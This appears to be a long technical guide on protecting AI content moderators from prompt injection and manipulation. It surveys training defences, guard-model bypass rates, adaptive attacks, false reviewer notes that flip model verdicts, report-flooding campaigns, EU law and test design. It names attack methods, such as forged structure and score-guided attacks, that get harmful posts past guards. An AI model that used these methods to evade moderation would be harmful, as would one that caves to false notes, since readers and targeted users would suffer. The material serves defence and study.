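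Newer training makes the ranking more reliable. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept inventing attacks on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and used small programs to check the answers. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model was slightly worse as a chatbot, beating an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons instead of 71%. In some of the training tasks, the model reads a message and picks one answer from a fixed list, much as a moderator does, but most of the published tests concern chatbots that must keep a secret or obey a restriction.

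*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes a similar approach with pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions. It runs each instruction as a program to get the exact output that obeying it would produce.

### Tokens that a post cannot contain

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, set out to give language models the separation of instructions from data that parameterised queries give databases.

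StruQ reserves a few tokens to mark where instructions end and data begins, and its software deletes anything in the data that would turn into one of them. An outsider can still type something that looks like a boundary, but it reaches the model as ordinary tokens. The model has to learn to treat only the reserved tokens as boundaries.

In StruQ's training, about half the examples are ordinary and most of the rest have an extra instruction in the data, sometimes with imitation labels. The correct answer always follows the operator's instruction, not the extra one. On two models with 7 billion parameters, this training cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less. The strongest computer-optimised attack still succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other.

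Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, suggest that StruQ fell short because it shows the model only the right answer. SecAlign also shows it the wrong one, the answer to the injected instruction, and trains it to minimise

L = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here *x* is the input with an injection, y⁺ is the right answer and y⁻ is the wrong one. *p* is the probability the model gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. The loss falls as the right answer becomes more likely and the wrong one less likely. After this training, optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time.

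A moderator may gain less from this than a chatbot. A chatbot has countless possible answers, so training can make one more likely without making another particular answer much less likely. When the only answers are "safe" and "unsafe", raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. The SecAlign paper makes the same point about classifiers in general.

Training can also make a model ignore legitimate instructions. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign's approach to a model with 70 billion parameters. When the injections were always in the same place during training, the model learned to ignore any instruction there, including the user's, and completed only 15.5% of an agent's ordinary tasks. Varying their position raised this to 84.5%.

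Kanwat tested reserved tokens on Shieldstral without training the model on them. The bypass rate was 76.8%, compared with 75.0% without the tokens. Reserved tokens mark a boundary that a post's author can't forge, but that boundary doesn't help if the model hasn't learned what the tokens mean.

An advantage of Kanwat's version for moderation is that it deletes nothing. The software converts the post to tokens separately, with the special tokens switched off, so an imitation boundary stays in the post as ordinary text and the guard can judge it. An operator who copies this has to check the model's vocabulary first, because any added token that ordinary text can still produce cannot serve as a boundary. That was true of 242 of the 249 added tokens on ShieldGemma and none on Shieldstral.

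### Training the guard to judge every part

StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore injected text. This suits an assistant summarising an email, but a moderator can't ignore any part of a post, because readers will see all of it. A moderator that learned to skip anything resembling an injection would also skip a threat written inside one.

Kanwat therefore trained Shieldstral to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. A frozen copy of the original guard scores the whole text and each part separately, and the highest of those scores becomes the target:

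target(c) = max( f₀(c), maxₛ f₀(s) )

Here *c* is the whole text, *s* is any of its parts, and f₀ is the original guard's score.

Suppose the original guard gives the vermin comment a score of 0.93. The comment's author then adds forged structure containing a harmless sentence that scores 0.02 alone, and the score for the whole post drops to 0.03. The training target is the highest of these three scores, so training pushes the guard's score for the whole post back up to 0.93. If the forged structure instead contains a threat that scores 0.97 and the comment is harmless and scores 0.04, the target is 0.97. An ordinary post isn't split into parts in this training, so its target is the score the original guard gave it.

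The maximum doesn't depend on which part is the injection, and it includes the whole text for the same reason as in the filter that scores pieces separately. Unlike that filter, the trained guard needs only one run per post.

The training set had 16,250 examples. Of these, 15,000 came from 5,000 texts, each used once unchanged and twice with additions, nearly all of which were forgeries. The other 1,250 were harmless texts with label-like formatting, such as FAQs and chat logs, to teach the guard not to flag a post for its formatting alone. Training took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

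The table compares this with other ways of training Shieldstral. The middle column covers kinds of forgery that were not in the training data. The last column gives the share of harmless texts that the guard flagged when the forgery inside them contained something harmful, which it should flag.

| Version of Shieldstral | Bypass rate | Harmful text in a forgery flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 100% |
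| Reserved tokens, no training | 76.8% | 100% |
| Trained to score the post as if the forgery were absent | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Trained on the original texts' true labels | 0.9–1.1% | 8.0–8.6% |
| Trained to score the most harmful part | 0.8–1.6% | 100% |
| The same, with reserved tokens | 0.9% | 100% |

All four trained versions look excellent if an operator checks only the bypass rate. The last column shows that two of them had learned to overlook harmful text inside a forgery. (The bypass rate for true labels comes from an easier test, with added sentences that the guard had seen in training. When the harmful sentences were new as well, the versions in the bottom two rows flagged between 95.5% and 98.7%.)

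Measured performance on clean content changed little. Recall fell from 47.1% to between 46.4% and 46.7%, and wrong flags fell from 5.9% to just over 5%. However, the test was too small to rule out a larger loss of recall. For the version with reserved tokens, the plausible change ranged from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.8, and Kanwat had set 2 points as the largest acceptable loss.

The trained guard still misses more than half of harmful texts when nobody is attacking, because it learned from the original guard's scores. Training on true labels raised recall to about 84%, with wrong flags at 13% to 15%. Kanwat did not combine true labels with the rule about the most harmful part, but combining them seems like the obvious next experiment.

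Results on other guards were mixed. The same training cut Llama Guard 3's bypass rate from 82.0% to 2.5%, but raised its rate of wrong flags on harmless texts carrying a harmless forgery from 2.4% to 22.5%. On Qwen3Guard, that rate rose from 10.5% to 25.9%. Kanwat doesn't know why. A security forum that wanted to use either guard would first have to measure the rate of wrong flags on its own posts.

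### Attackers who adapt

Kanwat then tested the trained guard against an adaptive attack program that received the guard's exact score after every attempt and had up to 300 attempts per text. The program got 47 of 50 harmful texts past the trained guard and all 50 past the untrained version. Adding reserved tokens reduced the 47 to 34. This was the only test in which the tokens clearly helped, and the comparison used one training run of each version.

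Prepared forgeries did much worse than the guided program. Kanwat tried 684 of them on each text without using the scores to improve them, and only 4 of the 50 texts got through. Access to the scores probably explains much of the gap but may not explain all of it, because the guided program could also use harmless text unlike any in the training data.

Most of the guided program's successes used an arrangement that appeared in fewer than 2% of the attacked training examples. As with *Meta-SecAlign*, the guard seems to have learned too much from where the forgeries usually appeared. More varied training might fix that, but it wouldn't fix everything, because for 26 of the 47 texts the program also succeeded using harmless text and no forgery. The remaining weakness in those cases is dilution or distraction.

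An operator can at least keep the scores private. This helps less with a model that anyone can download, because an attacker can run a copy and read its scores. Kanwat has published a trained version of Shieldstral, so if an operator adopts it unchanged, an attacker can download the same guard.

Other trained defences have failed in the same way. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and got success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original evaluations of most had found rates near zero. Their attack on StruQ succeeded in every case they tested. Against Meta-SecAlign, their attack succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for standard attacks. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together beat every defence they faced.

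The researchers used a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much work that would take. A troll who has five attempts and can't see the score is a much weaker opponent. The results still mean that an operator should not rely on a vendor's figure from tests against a fixed list of attacks.

Nasr and colleagues argue that training helps only if it includes attacks optimised against the model as it learns. *PIPETTE* (2026) similarly notes that StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign all train on templated or hand-designed injections. Guo and colleagues generate new attacks throughout training. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) does the same, and counts a blocked attack as a success only if the agent still completes the user's task.

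The best recent result comes from Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*. They train the model by judging each token of its answer separately, so it can learn that most of the answer was right and one sentence came from the injection. They trained a separate attacking model against each model they tested and gave it ten tries per example. These attackers succeeded on 94.0% of examples against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD, which did as well as the undefended model on ordinary tasks. This is good evidence against the view that training can never protect a model from adaptive attacks, though Peng and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may break theirs.

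SecOPD would need changes before it could protect a moderator. It trains the model to answer as if the injection were absent, and training Shieldstral to do this made it overlook harmful text inside forgeries. Its feedback on each token also matters less when the whole answer is one word, though it could help a moderator that writes out its reasoning first. The method requires software to tell the model which text is trusted, but this is easy for a moderator because the whole post is untrusted.

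### Why restricting actions doesn't protect a verdict

Some designs aim to limit the damage when an attacker fools the model. The best known is CaMeL, a 2025 design for AI agents that use tools such as email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets which actions the agent will take. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software then runs the program and checks each action against security rules.

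An injection in an email can influence what the second model writes, but it can't add a step to the program. In tests on groups of cooperating agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it.

For a moderator, the program would be very short. It would fetch the post, ask the second model whether the post breaks the rules, and publish it if the answer is no. The design protects the program's choice of actions but not the second model's answer. An attacker who changes that answer to no doesn't need to add a step, because the program then publishes the post as it would any acceptable one.

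*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) confirms this limit. It notes that controlling actions does nothing when the harm lies in the text the model produces, such as a misleading summary, and that the CaMeL paper explicitly lists preventing such harm as a non-goal. Moderation is always a task in which untrusted text has to decide a consequential action, a kind of task the 2026 paper describes as the deepest open problem for such designs.

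Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discuss a closer case, software that ranks job applicants. They recommend having a separate model read each résumé and return only a score or a few fixed facts. A résumé containing an injection then can't discredit other candidates, but it can still raise its own rank.

They consider that tolerable, partly because an applicant could get the same result by sending a better-looking résumé. A scam advertiser doesn't have that option, because an honest advert would not sell the fake product. In moderation, the attacker's entire goal is to raise their own score, which is only a side effect in the résumé example.

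Restrictions still help contain an attack. If the moderator judges each post in a separate run, an injection in one post can't change the verdict on the next. If it has no tools, an injection can't make it delete an account or send a message. An injection could still spread through the moderator's written explanation, which may quote the post. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that text one agent treats as untrusted can reach another agent as a trusted instruction, even when CaMeL protects both. A platform that uses a second model for appeals should therefore give that model the explanation as untrusted material, or give it only the verdict.

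## Deciding what a verdict may trigger and when a person looks

Restricting a moderator's tools doesn't protect its verdict, but the platform still decides what a verdict leads to. It can publish the post, hold it for another check, show it to fewer people, remove it, or send it to a person. The right choice depends on how likely the post is to break the rules and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

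### Putting a price on the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rules, *M* the loss from a miss, *W* the loss from a wrong flag and *r* the loss from a human review. The average loss is *pM* for publishing the post, (1 − *p*)*W* for removing it and *r* for reviewing it. The table applies these formulas to the vermin comment and to an advert. The loss values are invented, and the example assumes that the score is the true probability, the reviewer is always right and waiting adds no loss.

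| | Comment scoring 0.62 | Advert scoring 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | €4 | €200 |
| Cost of a wrong flag | €2 | €20 |
| Average cost of publishing | €2.48 | €10 |
| Average cost of removing | €0.76 | €19 |
| Cost of a review | €0.50 | €2 |

A person should review both comments and adverts, but at different thresholds. Review is the cheapest option for comments that score between 0.125 and 0.75, and for adverts that score between 0.01 and 0.90. A platform that used its comment thresholds for adverts would publish an advert with a 10% chance of being a scam without review.

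The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the reviewer gets one case in ten wrong, reviewing the comment costs about €0.82 and removing it becomes slightly cheaper. The platform also has to count other people's losses. Buyers lose money to a scam advert while the platform earns money from it, so a platform that counts only its own losses will publish too much.

Actions that are hard to undo need much stronger evidence. If wrongly deleting an account costs €200, a 50-cent review is cheaper than automatic deletion unless the model's confidence is above 99.75%.

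Limiting a comment's reach is a mixture of publishing and removing it. If both costs grow in proportion to the audience, showing the comment to half its usual audience costs €1.62, which is more than removing it would cost. A limit makes more sense as a temporary measure, or when the platform has reason to distrust the score.

The score is the part of this calculation that an attacker can change. Suppose a seller adds attack text to a scam advert and its score drops from 0.95 to 0.005. The expected loss from publishing it then appears to be €1, less than the €2 cost of a review, so the platform publishes it and buyers lose €200. Limiting the reach of every new advertiser, whatever the score, would reduce this loss. If the advert reaches only a twentieth of its usual audience before a second check, buyers lose about €10. The limit would also slow down honest new advertisers.

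Even a poor alarm can be useful for adverts. In the earlier example, only 0.9% of the injection detector's alarms were correct. If every injection hides a scam, an alarm raises the probability that this advert is a scam from 0.005 to about 0.014. The average cost of publishing it rises to €2.80, so a review is worth the money. For a comment, the same alarm adds less than four cents to the average cost of publishing.

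### Adding a second model

A second model costs less than a person, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each model passes 20% of harmful posts and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same posts, 20% still get through, and the second model adds only cost and wrong flags.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Lu and colleagues measured how far four language models agreed about hateful posts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. On one set of posts, it was 0.32 at first and rose to 0.43 when the models received false feedback excusing the posts. For two models that each pass 20%, a kappa of 0.43 means that both pass

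0.2² + 0.43 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.11,

or 11% of harmful posts. That is much better than 20%, but nearly three times what independence would give.

Pairing two guard models gives poor protection against forged structure, since one fixed forgery got past all five of Kanwat's guards more than 70% of the time. Pairing a trained classifier with a policy-prompted moderator should work better, since only the moderator is open to prompt injection, but a platform would still have to test the pair on its own posts.

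How the platform combines the two models' verdicts matters as much as which models it picks. An attacker has to mislead both models if the platform publishes a post only when both pass it, but just one if the platform acts only when both flag it. The first rule produces more wrong flags, close to 10% of acceptable posts if each model wrongly flags 5% and their errors are independent, so a disagreement should lead to a hold or a review, not to removal. The second model should not see the first model's verdict before judging the post, because it might be influenced by it.

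### When the reviewer's note is false

In some systems, a human reviewer comments on the model's verdict and the model then decides again. In August 2026, Lu and colleagues tested what happens when the comment is wrong. They used two public collections, one of social media posts involving stereotypes and one focused on implicit hate speech. Each model first judged a post without a comment. It then judged the post again after seeing its own verdict and a comment, supposedly from a trained human annotator, that supported the wrong answer.

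The four kinds of note were a simple disagreement, a stricter or looser definition of hate speech, a reason specific to the post, and a combination of the definition and the reason. GPT-5.1 drafted the reasons and people checked them. The table shows each model's accuracy on the first collection with the kind of note that lowered it most.

| Model | All posts, before → after | Hateful posts | Acceptable posts |
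|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% → 63.4% | 77.7% → 56.1% | 90.1% → 70.6% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 84.8% → 43.7% | 89.3% → 53.8% | 80.2% → 33.6% |
| Claude-4.5 | 85.6% → 37.6% | 82.5% → 34.1% | 88.7% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% → 22.3% | 85.2% → 38.1% | 66.6% → 6.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% → 45.1% | 65.0% → 59.8% | 91.5% → 30.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0% → 4.2% | 75.1% → 0.8% | 70.9% → 7.5% |

Five of the six models ended up with accuracy below 50%, worse than chance. Plain disagreement alone lowered Claude-4.5 to 41.8%, though GPT-5.1 still scored 80.5%. Greater size didn't help in the Qwen3.5 family, where the largest of three models was the most accurate before the false notes and the least accurate after them.

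Most models were easier to push into condemning harmless posts than into excusing hateful ones. On the second collection, notes with both a definition and a reason cut the accuracy of the four main models by an average of 69.7% on acceptable posts and 23.1% on hateful ones. Llama-3.1-8B instead excused hateful posts more readily on both collections. The table also shows GPT-5.1 losing slightly more accuracy on hateful posts, so the direction can depend on the posts as well as the model. Operators need to know the direction because excusing hateful posts helps trolls, while condemning harmless ones helps people who want somebody silenced.

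Defensive instructions helped one of the two models the researchers tried them on. Telling Qwen3-8B to set aside the annotator's opinion raised its accuracy on the first collection from 22.3% to 44.3%, still far below the original 75.9%. The same instruction raised Gemma4-E4B's accuracy by only about two points. Adding a second note that supported the right answer seemed to work better mainly because both models then called almost everything hateful. Qwen3-8B got 99.8% of hateful posts right but only 7.6% of acceptable ones. A platform also wouldn't know which answer the second note should support.

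Training on exchanges of this kind helped much more, with Qwen3-8B falling only from 87.6% to 84.6%. But the published results for the trained models cover only false notes, so the models might also have learned to ignore correct ones.

Correct notes raised the accuracy of an untrained Qwen3-8B to as much as 97.3%, which suggests that the model largely adopts the note's conclusion, so there is little point in asking it to decide again. A platform that trusts the reviewer can let the reviewer's decision stand. Otherwise, the note shouldn't reach the model that gives the verdict. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell further when the researchers followed a false note with a neutral request to look again, so asking the same model to reconsider doesn't amount to a fresh review either.

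A troll normally can't write a reviewer's note, but anyone can write a report or an appeal. Lu and colleagues didn't test reports or appeals, and a user's claim might influence a model less than a trained annotator's.

### Reports and appeals as a weapon

Some platforms automatically hide a post after enough reports and keep it hidden until a moderator reviews it, according to *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* (2023). Groups can exploit this by reporting posts they dislike, and can also use reports to waste moderators' time. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) cites earlier research on such reporting campaigns against sex workers and LGBTQ+ people.

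Most reports may still be sincere. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that reports on Yahoo Answers were very likely to be valid when human inspectors checked them, although users faced no penalty for false ones. The study covered only one site and is more than a decade old, but it is a reason not to ignore reports. The number of reports should affect how soon a person looks at a post but not what they decide.

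Suppose 500 accounts each file 20 false reports in a day. At 30 seconds each, the 10,000 reports take about 83 hours to review. A limit of three reports per account cuts this to 12.5 hours. If all the reports concern the same ten posts, reviewing each post once takes five minutes. Rate limits therefore matter most when a campaign spreads its reports over many posts. They can also restrict legitimate reporters, such as an anti-fraud charity that may have good reason to report hundreds of adverts a day.

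Attackers can also fill the queue with harmless posts of their own that the moderator wrongly flags. The strings HiddenLayer found, for example, could flip guard models' verdicts in either direction. Limiting the review time each account can use would contain this, unless the attacker has many accounts.

A full review queue affects other users' posts. If the flood triples the effective cost of reviewing a comment to €1.50, review is never the cheapest option in the earlier example. The platform would then publish every comment that scores below about 0.33 and remove the rest, including many that a person would have restored. This would help both a troll who posts a borderline insult and a group trying to get someone removed.

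Independent re-review limits the damage when a false report succeeds. The second reviewer should see the post and the rule, but not the number of reports, the first verdict or the model's explanation. Similarly, the platform can have one model judge the post without the text of the report or appeal, and another judge it with that text. If the verdicts differ, a person should decide. A difference doesn't prove manipulation, because the text may contain real context, such as evidence that an insult was a quotation.

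### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, allows software to make the first decision alone. According to the Council of the EU's published text, a platform that restricts a post, including by showing it to fewer people, must give the author its reasons and disclose any use of automation. The duty doesn't cover "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a platform doesn't have to explain its decisions to a mass scam advertiser, who could learn from the explanation.

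Users have at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The Act doesn't say how closely staff must review each complaint, so it is unclear whether quickly approving a model's recommendation would be enough. People who report a post can also complain if it stays up, so a post the model missed can get a second review, but only if somebody noticed it.

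The Act also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing reports and complaints from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. Platforms must consider the number of such submissions, their share of the total, how serious the misuse is and, where possible, the intention behind it. This should stop one persistent false reporter, but it is much less useful against 500 accounts that each file a single report.

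Platforms can't simply refuse free text, because the Act requires them to make it easy for people to explain why they think a post is illegal. Small companies are exempt from most of these duties, so a hobby forum has fewer of them.

Users can take a dispute to an independent body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Where it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 52% of cases about removed posts and 63% of cases about posts left up. People chose to bring these disputes, so the percentages are not error rates. Many other cases end in a default decision for the user because the platform doesn't send the content.

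Enforcement is still under way. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that the ways Meta lets users report illegal content and challenge decisions fall short of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Fines can reach 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

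### Whether the published figures would reveal manipulation

Platforms must publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports in a common EU format, which cover the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
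|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user posts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, adverts | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

When violations are rare, a moderation system can be highly accurate and still miss many of them. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a system with Facebook's precision and recall would miss 48% of violations but still classify 99.95% of posts correctly. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is so low that it probably measures something different from the other figures, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether it is comparable.

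Platforms also record automation inconsistently. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their individual decisions as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, although it made almost all of them on the day the content appeared.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that the EU's rules don't define accuracy. A platform could count every decision that nobody successfully appealed as correct, and granting fewer appeals would then improve its score. The three authors, who work at Meta, propose using appeals only to set a minimum. If *R* removals out of *D* end in reversal and at most a share ε of those reversals were undeserved, the error rate among removals is at least

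(1 − ε)*R* / *D*.

If a platform promised an error rate of 3% and reversed 47,000 of a million removals, it broke its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were undeserved. This method doesn't depend on who appeals, but the Act doesn't require platforms to promise a rate in advance. Anyone who persuades an AI system to grant an undeserved appeal would increase ε, so the platform needs to know how often this happens before it relies on the result.

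Appeals against removals can't reveal successful attacks on the moderator, because an attacker whose post gets through has nothing to appeal. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) says that users contested 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years and that platforms overturned about 30% of them, but we can learn almost nothing about injected text from these appeals. User reports of posts left up are more useful. If a platform correctly removes a million posts and later confirms that it wrongly left up 140,000 others, its recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%, though this figure doesn't show why the moderator missed those posts.

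Recall would fall if attacks succeeded often enough, but a small campaign would be hard to detect. Suppose a platform has ten million violations in six months and catches 94% of them. An attack that gets another 50,000 through lowers recall to 93.5%, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. If the platform measures recall with a model that shares the moderator's weakness, the figure might not fall at all. Agarwal and colleagues warn of the same problem when the moderator, appeal reviewers and auditors all misread a rule in the same way.

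The Act requires platforms to publish one count that bears directly on manipulation, the number of suspensions for manifestly unfounded reports and complaints. It covers only the people a platform has caught, and a rise could mean more abuse or stricter enforcement. Platforms don't have to publish how many posts contained injected text or how many verdicts that text changed.

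## Testing the moderator and monitoring it in use

The figures that platforms have to publish wouldn't reveal a successful attack, so operators have to look for attacks themselves, both before release and while the moderator is in use. It helps to write down which results would be acceptable before testing, because a disappointing number is easy to excuse once a team has spent months on a system. Kanwat recorded predictions in advance and published the ones that failed. One failed prediction was that instructions alone would get at most 10% of flagged texts past any guard. More than 10% got past ShieldGemma.

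### Ordinary posts first

A bypass rate means little unless the operator also knows how the moderator handles ordinary posts. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) provides a convenient starting set of about 200 texts from each of seven published collections, roughly half of them harmful. Of the models Hu tested, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the acceptable texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. A test report should always give the two error rates separately, because overall accuracy (54% for Llama and 68% for OLMo) does not show that the models fail in opposite directions.

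Published collections don't follow any one platform's rules, so an operator should add a few hundred posts from its own site, labelled by people who know its rules. Having a language model write the test posts is cheaper but can favour related models. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 moderation systems. In the first run, a small Mistral model scored about 97% and won by a suspiciously wide margin. Another Mistral model had written some of the harmful texts. After the researchers paraphrased those texts with different software, the winner's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

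The rate of wrong flags also depends on how hard the acceptable posts are to judge. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, and Qwen3Guard 8B wrongly flagged none of their harmless requests. In Kanwat's tests, which included texts that guards tend to over-flag, the 0.6B version wrongly flagged 27.8%. The smaller model is probably worse, but the harder texts must explain some of the difference.

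An operator who uses scores to decide what to review should also check that they match how often the moderator is right. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main test were overconfident, so a score of 0.9 was right less than 90% of the time. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of every score by a single number, fitted on labelled texts. It reduced the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict.

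### What a bypass rate means for 100 harmful posts

The next step is to add attack text to the harmful posts and count how many still get caught. If *R* is the clean recall, *B* the bypass rate and *a* the share of harmful posts that carry attack text, the share caught is

R(1 − aB).

This assumes that if the moderator misses a post without attack text, it also misses the post with attack text. The table shows the formula applied to Kanwat's figures for Shieldstral, including those for the defence that trains the guard to score a post by its most harmful part.

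| Version of Shieldstral | Clean recall | Bypass rate | Caught per 100, all attacked | Caught per 100, one in ten attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.1% | 75.0% | 12 | 44 |
| Trained to score the most harmful part | 46.4–46.7% | 0.8–1.6% | 46 | 46–47 |
| Trained on true labels | 83.3–84.6% | 0.9–1.1% | 83 | 84 |

If every harmful post carries attack text, the defence raises the number caught from 12 to about 46 of every 100. Nearly all of the 54 that still get through are posts the guard would have missed anyway. If only one harmful post in ten carries attack text, the defence catches two or three more per hundred, while the version in the bottom row, with its better recall, catches about 40 more. That version also wrongly flags more posts and overlooks harmful text inside a forgery. Still, a team that spends its whole budget on injection may be neglecting a larger problem, the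 guard's low recall.

The two rates also come from different samples. Kanwat measured the original guard's recall on 801 harmful texts and its bypass rate on 297 texts it had flagged, so multiplying the rates gives only an estimate. In another of Kanwat's samples, recall was 50%, which would give 12 or 13 posts caught instead of 12. An operator can avoid this problem by applying the attack to every harmful post in the recall test and counting how many the moderator still catches.

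Each rate needs a *confidence interval*, a range that shows how far chance could have moved it. For a rate of 47.1% across 801 texts, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 51%. Small tests leave more doubt. When a command got none of 75 requests past Shieldstral, the interval for its success rate still reached 5%.

Trying 20 attacks on each of 50 posts doesn't produce 1,000 independent results, because a post that resists one attack will often resist the next. The usual remedy is a *bootstrap*, in which software draws posts at random, with repeats, and recalculates the bypass rate from all the attempts on the posts it drew. It does this a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

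### Attacks kept out of training

A detector can look perfect when its test attacks resemble its training attacks. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained the same kind of classifier in two ways. Accuracy was 100% when the test was a random tenth of the training prompts, but 75.5% when three whole types of attack were left out of training. Flagging every prompt would have given a higher F1 than the second classifier (79.5% against 77.9%), since two-thirds of the test prompts were attacks. Adding only 24 examples of the missing types to the training data raised the result on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%, so the classifier had evidently learned particular kinds of attack rather than what they have in common.

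*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) describes a similar problem with whole datasets. Fomin trained classifiers on the internal signals of language models, using 18 collections of prompts, and measured how often a classifier ranked an attack above a harmless prompt. With one model, the figure was 99.6% when training and test prompts came from the same collections, but 91.2% when each collection in turn was left out of training. Across four models, the gap was 8.0 to 16.5 points. Some collections contained only attacks and others only harmless prompts, so a classifier could often identify an attack by recognising which collection it came from.

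An operator should therefore keep at least one family of attacks and one source of posts away from everyone who trains or tunes the moderator. Shire and Kim also kept all paraphrases of a text in the same part of their data, and published checksums that would expose any later change to the test set. The operator should also set the threshold before the final test. In five training runs of one detector that differed only in their random starting points, the best threshold on separate tuning data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so a threshold copied from an earlier version could be badly wrong.

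### Harmless posts that resemble attacks

A detector can achieve a high detection rate by flagging everything unusual. One published detector in Akhi's test caught every attack but also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues wrapped harmless requests in the ways jailbreakers wrap harmful ones. The typical specialised detector flagged 50.4% of these requests, while the typical general-purpose language model flagged 14.2%. Lakera Guard had the best detection rate in that comparison, 95.3%, but wrongly flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests.

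This part of the test set should contain posts from the site's users that look suspicious, such as pasted chat logs, game instructions or articles quoting an injection. A second person should label a sample without seeing the first person's labels. When Shire and Kim did this with 200 of their harmless prompts, the two people disagreed on one, a refusal message from a content moderator.

### Harmful text among harmless text

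In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful texts among neutral Wikipedia passages and measured how many the guards still caught.

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
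| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0% |

Llama Guard 4 lost more than half its recall when texts reached 1,000 words. Few comments are that long, but the web page behind an advert easily can be. WildGuard gave no usable verdict on 39.7% of the longest texts, which is another reason for an operator to check what the platform does when the moderator returns no verdict.

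The researchers also repeated the harmful text until it filled the same space, to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Average recall then fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when harmless text surrounded it. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution. Operators should include the same control, because the two problems need different fixes. Scoring a post in parts helps with dilution, while a model that performs poorly on long input may need a length limit.

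The guard gpt-oss-safeguard held up best here, but forged structure got past it every time in Kanwat's tests, so a guard's resistance to one kind of added text is not evidence that it will resist another.

### An authorised adaptive test

Tests with fixed attacks don't measure how well a defence works against an attacker who adapts to it. Kanwat's trained guard resisted nearly all the prepared forgeries but usually failed against a program that had access to its scores.

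An operator should give named testers written permission and a private copy of the system, so that no test post reaches a user or enters the live statistics. The testers shouldn't be the people who built the defence. They should get the same feedback and number of attempts as each attacker in the threat model, perhaps five attempts for a troll and 200 for a campaign. A separate run in which the testers have full knowledge of the defence would show whether it can fail at all.

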